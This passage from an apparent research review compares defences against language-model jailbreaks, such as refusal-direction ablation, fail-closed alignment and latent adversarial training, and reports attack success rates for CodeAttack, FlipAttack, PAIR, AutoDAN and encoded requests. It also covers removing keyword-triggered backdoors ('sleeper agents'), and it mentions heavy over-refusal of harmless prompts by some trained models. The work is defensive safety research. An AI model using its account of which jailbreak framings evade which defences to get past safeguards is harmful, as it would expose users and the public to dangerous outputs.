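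A poor direction might explain why DeepRefusal works less well on Mistral overall, but not why code requests in particular get through. Mistral may not detect the harm in a request written as code, and then a second way of refusing would not help. Circuit breakers may do better because they act on the internal states that lead to a harmful answer. They are not a general remedy, though, since CodeAttack succeeded against them on 45.7% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 42.1% of requests to Llama-2-7B.

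Researchers could test this explanation by writing harmful and harmless requests in the CodeAttack format and comparing Mistral's activations on the two sets. If the activations overlap throughout the network, the model does not represent the harm. If they separate, the difference between their means is a new direction for the trainer to ablate.

### Reversed words and encoded requests

FlipAttack had a 21.5% success rate on the fail-closed version of Gemma-2-9B, and Coalson and Hong give a 95% interval of 16.4–27.7%. LAT and DeepRefusal both scored 0.0% on the same model, with an upper limit of 1.9%, so the choice of requests cannot explain the gap.

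Coalson and Hong observed that the attack often works when the model restores the word order. They conjecture that Gemma-2-9B is especially vulnerable because larger models are better at this. They acknowledge that the even larger Qwen2.5-14B does not fit this explanation, since the attack success rate on it was only 3.0%, and suggest that Gemma-2-9B may be an outlier.

FlipAttack suppressed the refusal direction almost completely in the prefix-trained version of Gemma-2-9B. Coalson and Hong don't report this measurement for the fail-closed model, which gave no harmful answers when they ablated either of two directions on its own. FlipAttack must therefore do more to the fail-closed model than remove one of those directions. It might suppress several at once, or prevent the model from recognising the harm. Restoring the fail-closed directions one at a time during the attack would help distinguish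 these explanations.

DeepRefusal trains against one direction and fail-closed alignment against up to ten, but training against more directions did not give broader protection in this case. Each method covers attacks that the other misses. On the same model, for example, PAIR succeeded on 26.0% of requests to the DeepRefusal version and 3.0% of requests to the fail-closed version.

Other failures of the fail-closed models also suggest limits to redundancy. When PAIR succeeded, the model had usually failed to recognise the harm behind a fictional scenario, so additional ways of refusing did not help. AutoDAN rarely succeeded. Its successful prompts told the model that it was in a special developer mode, and Coalson and Hong suggest that they may exploit something other than the refusal directions.

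Coalson and Hong tested fail-closed alignment on requests encoded in three ways: Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols; ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along; and the removal of all vowels. Average ASR over the five models fell from 1.3% to 0.1%. But ROT13 never worked on any original model, and Base64 worked on at most 1.5% of requests, probably because these models decode such text too poorly to give harmful answers. Only the removal of vowels tests the defence, and there ASR fell from 3.5% to 0.1%. The results are little evidence of how well the defence would work on models that can read encoded text fluently.

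### Backdoors with unknown triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Both LAT papers cite the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which behaved harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could make that backdoor stronger.

A difference in means cannot find a backdoor's direction unless some of the prompts activate the backdoor. Suppose a backdoor writes 4 into a third coordinate when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and takes effect above 3. Without the trigger, harmful prompts average $(4, 4, 0)$ and harmless ones $(0, 0, 0)$. The difference is $(4, 4, 0)$, and ablating that direction leaves the third coordinate unchanged, so the backdoor still works. A gradient search could push the third coordinate above 3 without knowing the trigger,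 as long as the limit on the perturbation's size allows it and the objective rewards the backdoor's behavior.

Researchers can compute a deception direction from a model's answers when it is told to lie, but that direction may not be active when the model deceives without being told to.

In 2024, Casper and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with untargeted latent adversarial training (LAT), which requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat, each pairing a keyword trigger with a nonsense response string. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples without triggers, using LAT, perturbed embeddings or random latent perturbations.

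Which method worked better depended on the fine-tuning data, even though the backdoors were the same. LAT gave a better trade-off between forgetting the backdoors and preserving normal text on one dataset, and perturbed embeddings did better on the other. With some settings, all three methods strengthened a backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues assumed the trainer did not know the trigger but had a rough idea of the harmful behaviour. They started with five models that Rando and colleagues had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. As a baseline, they used DPO to make each model prefer harmless answers on ordinary prompts. In the LAT version, an adversary first perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answer, and the trainer then applied DPO under that perturbation.

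A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives the average scores for four of the models:

| Model | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 2 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

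DPO alone left four of the five models with negative scores when the trigger was present, and it strengthened the backdoor in the fifth. Adding LAT removed most of the backdoor's effect. This is good evidence that free search can reach a mechanism that nobody has located.

Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their results when they suggest that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem. The trigger still lowered the score of every model in the table, by almost 4 points in model 3. The researchers also knew what kind of behaviour to search for, and a developer who suspects a hidden backdoor may not. Other researchers had planted these backdoors in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to deceptive behaviour that arises by itself in a much larger model.

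### What free search leaves out

Free search also covers only a limited set $S$, defined by its objective and size limit. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's positions, and Casper and colleagues clip perturbed activations to the range observed in the current batch.

The objective also matters. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, LAT that targeted no particular harmful answer worked about as well as targeted LAT against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. Even after targeted LAT, the researchers could get dangerous instructions from Llama-3-8B by framing a request as a question about school history.

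Training against a free adversary can also leave a well-known direction undefended. When Coalson and Hong ablated a difference-in-means direction in the LAT version of Gemma-2-2B, ASR was 56.5%, compared with 0.0% for both DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment. A developer who already knows about this attack has little reason to rely on the adversary's search to cover it.

Training sometimes protects a model against ablation of a direction it didn't target. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs only the token embeddings, yet Coalson and Hong's four CAT models each had an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 0.5% under ablation. Heavy over-refusal may explain part of this, since the two Llama models complied with only 18% and 20% of harmless XSTest prompts. Yu and colleagues' CAT models were far more vulnerable, with an ASR of 36.5–67.2% when the researchers ablated each layer's refusal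 direction. This accidental protection evidently depends on the training run or the form of the attack.

Free search can offer some protection against kinds of attack not used in training. Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT, with an adversary that never changed any weights, while training models to forget hazardous knowledge. They then tried to restore the knowledge by repeatedly fine-tuning the models on just two examples. This still recovered 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% for models trained without LAT.

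### Combining adversaries and holding back attacks

A developer who uses ablation can start by estimating directions from more varied prompts, including other languages, slang, code and reversed text. But averaging them into one direction could make ablation less effective. Suppose harmful English prompts lie at $(4, 0)$ and harmful Italian ones at $(0, 4)$, with harmless prompts at $(0, 0)$ in both languages. The combined difference in means is $(2, 2)$, and ablating it moves the harmful English prompts to $(2, -2)$, so they still differ from harmless ones. A safer method would be to compute a direction for each kind of prompt and ablate their whole span, as fail-closed alignment does with the directions from successive rounds.

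Repeating the search on the trained model can reveal directions that the first estimate missed, but in fail-closed alignment the later directions were barely active. A new search might find more if it used prompts from an attack that still works, such as FlipAttack on Gemma-2-9B, instead of plain harmful requests.

Targeted and free adversaries could also be combined. The papers discussed here treat ablation and free latent search as alternatives and do not train one model against both, but they test related combinations. Xie and colleagues needed both ablation and harmful prefixes to stop GCG on Llama-3-8B. Sheshadri and colleagues combined perturbed embeddings with LAT on Llama-2-7B, which gave the best average robustness of the methods they compared. When they added LAT to R2D2, training became unstable.

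Their backdoor experiment comes closest to combining partial knowledge with free search. A red team had guessed at the triggers, and the researchers added these guesses to some of the training prompts. The scores are for prompts with the real trigger:

| Model | DPO | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO and LAT | DPO and LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
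| 3 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The guesses improved LAT in all four models, but the guesses alone helped much less than LAT alone. Partial knowledge therefore worked better as a supplement to the search than as a substitute for it. On prompts without a trigger, adding the guesses to LAT lowered three models' scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points and raised the fourth model's score.

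For refusal, a trainer could ablate the known directions and let a gradient search perturb whatever remains. If the columns of $Q$ form an orthonormal basis for the known directions, the altered activation is

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h + \delta, \qquad Q^\top\delta = 0, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The condition $Q^\top\delta = 0$ keeps the search from using any of $\delta$'s limited size on directions the ablation has already removed. In the example with rules A and B, this adversary would turn $(4, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$ and then, with $\varepsilon = 3$, into $(0, 1)$, which defeats both rules. It would never produce $(4, 0)$, where the known direction is intact, so some batches should use the search without the ablation. The method would take about as much compute as LAT and might increase over-refusal, so a fair test would compare it with each adversary alone on the same data.

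Developers should hold out some types of attack from training, tuning and checkpoint selection, whichever adversary they choose. Casper and colleagues followed this principle in their image tests by removing two attacks that resembled the training adversary. Coalson and Hong chose their checkpoints using every type of jailbreak in their main comparison except GCG, so only GCG tests the chosen model on an unfamiliar type.

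The attacks a developer holds back should work in different ways, for example by changing the language, encoding the request or hiding it in fiction. They must also succeed often on the undefended model, which ROT13 did not. Once the developer has used the results to adjust training, testing the next version requires a new set of attacks.
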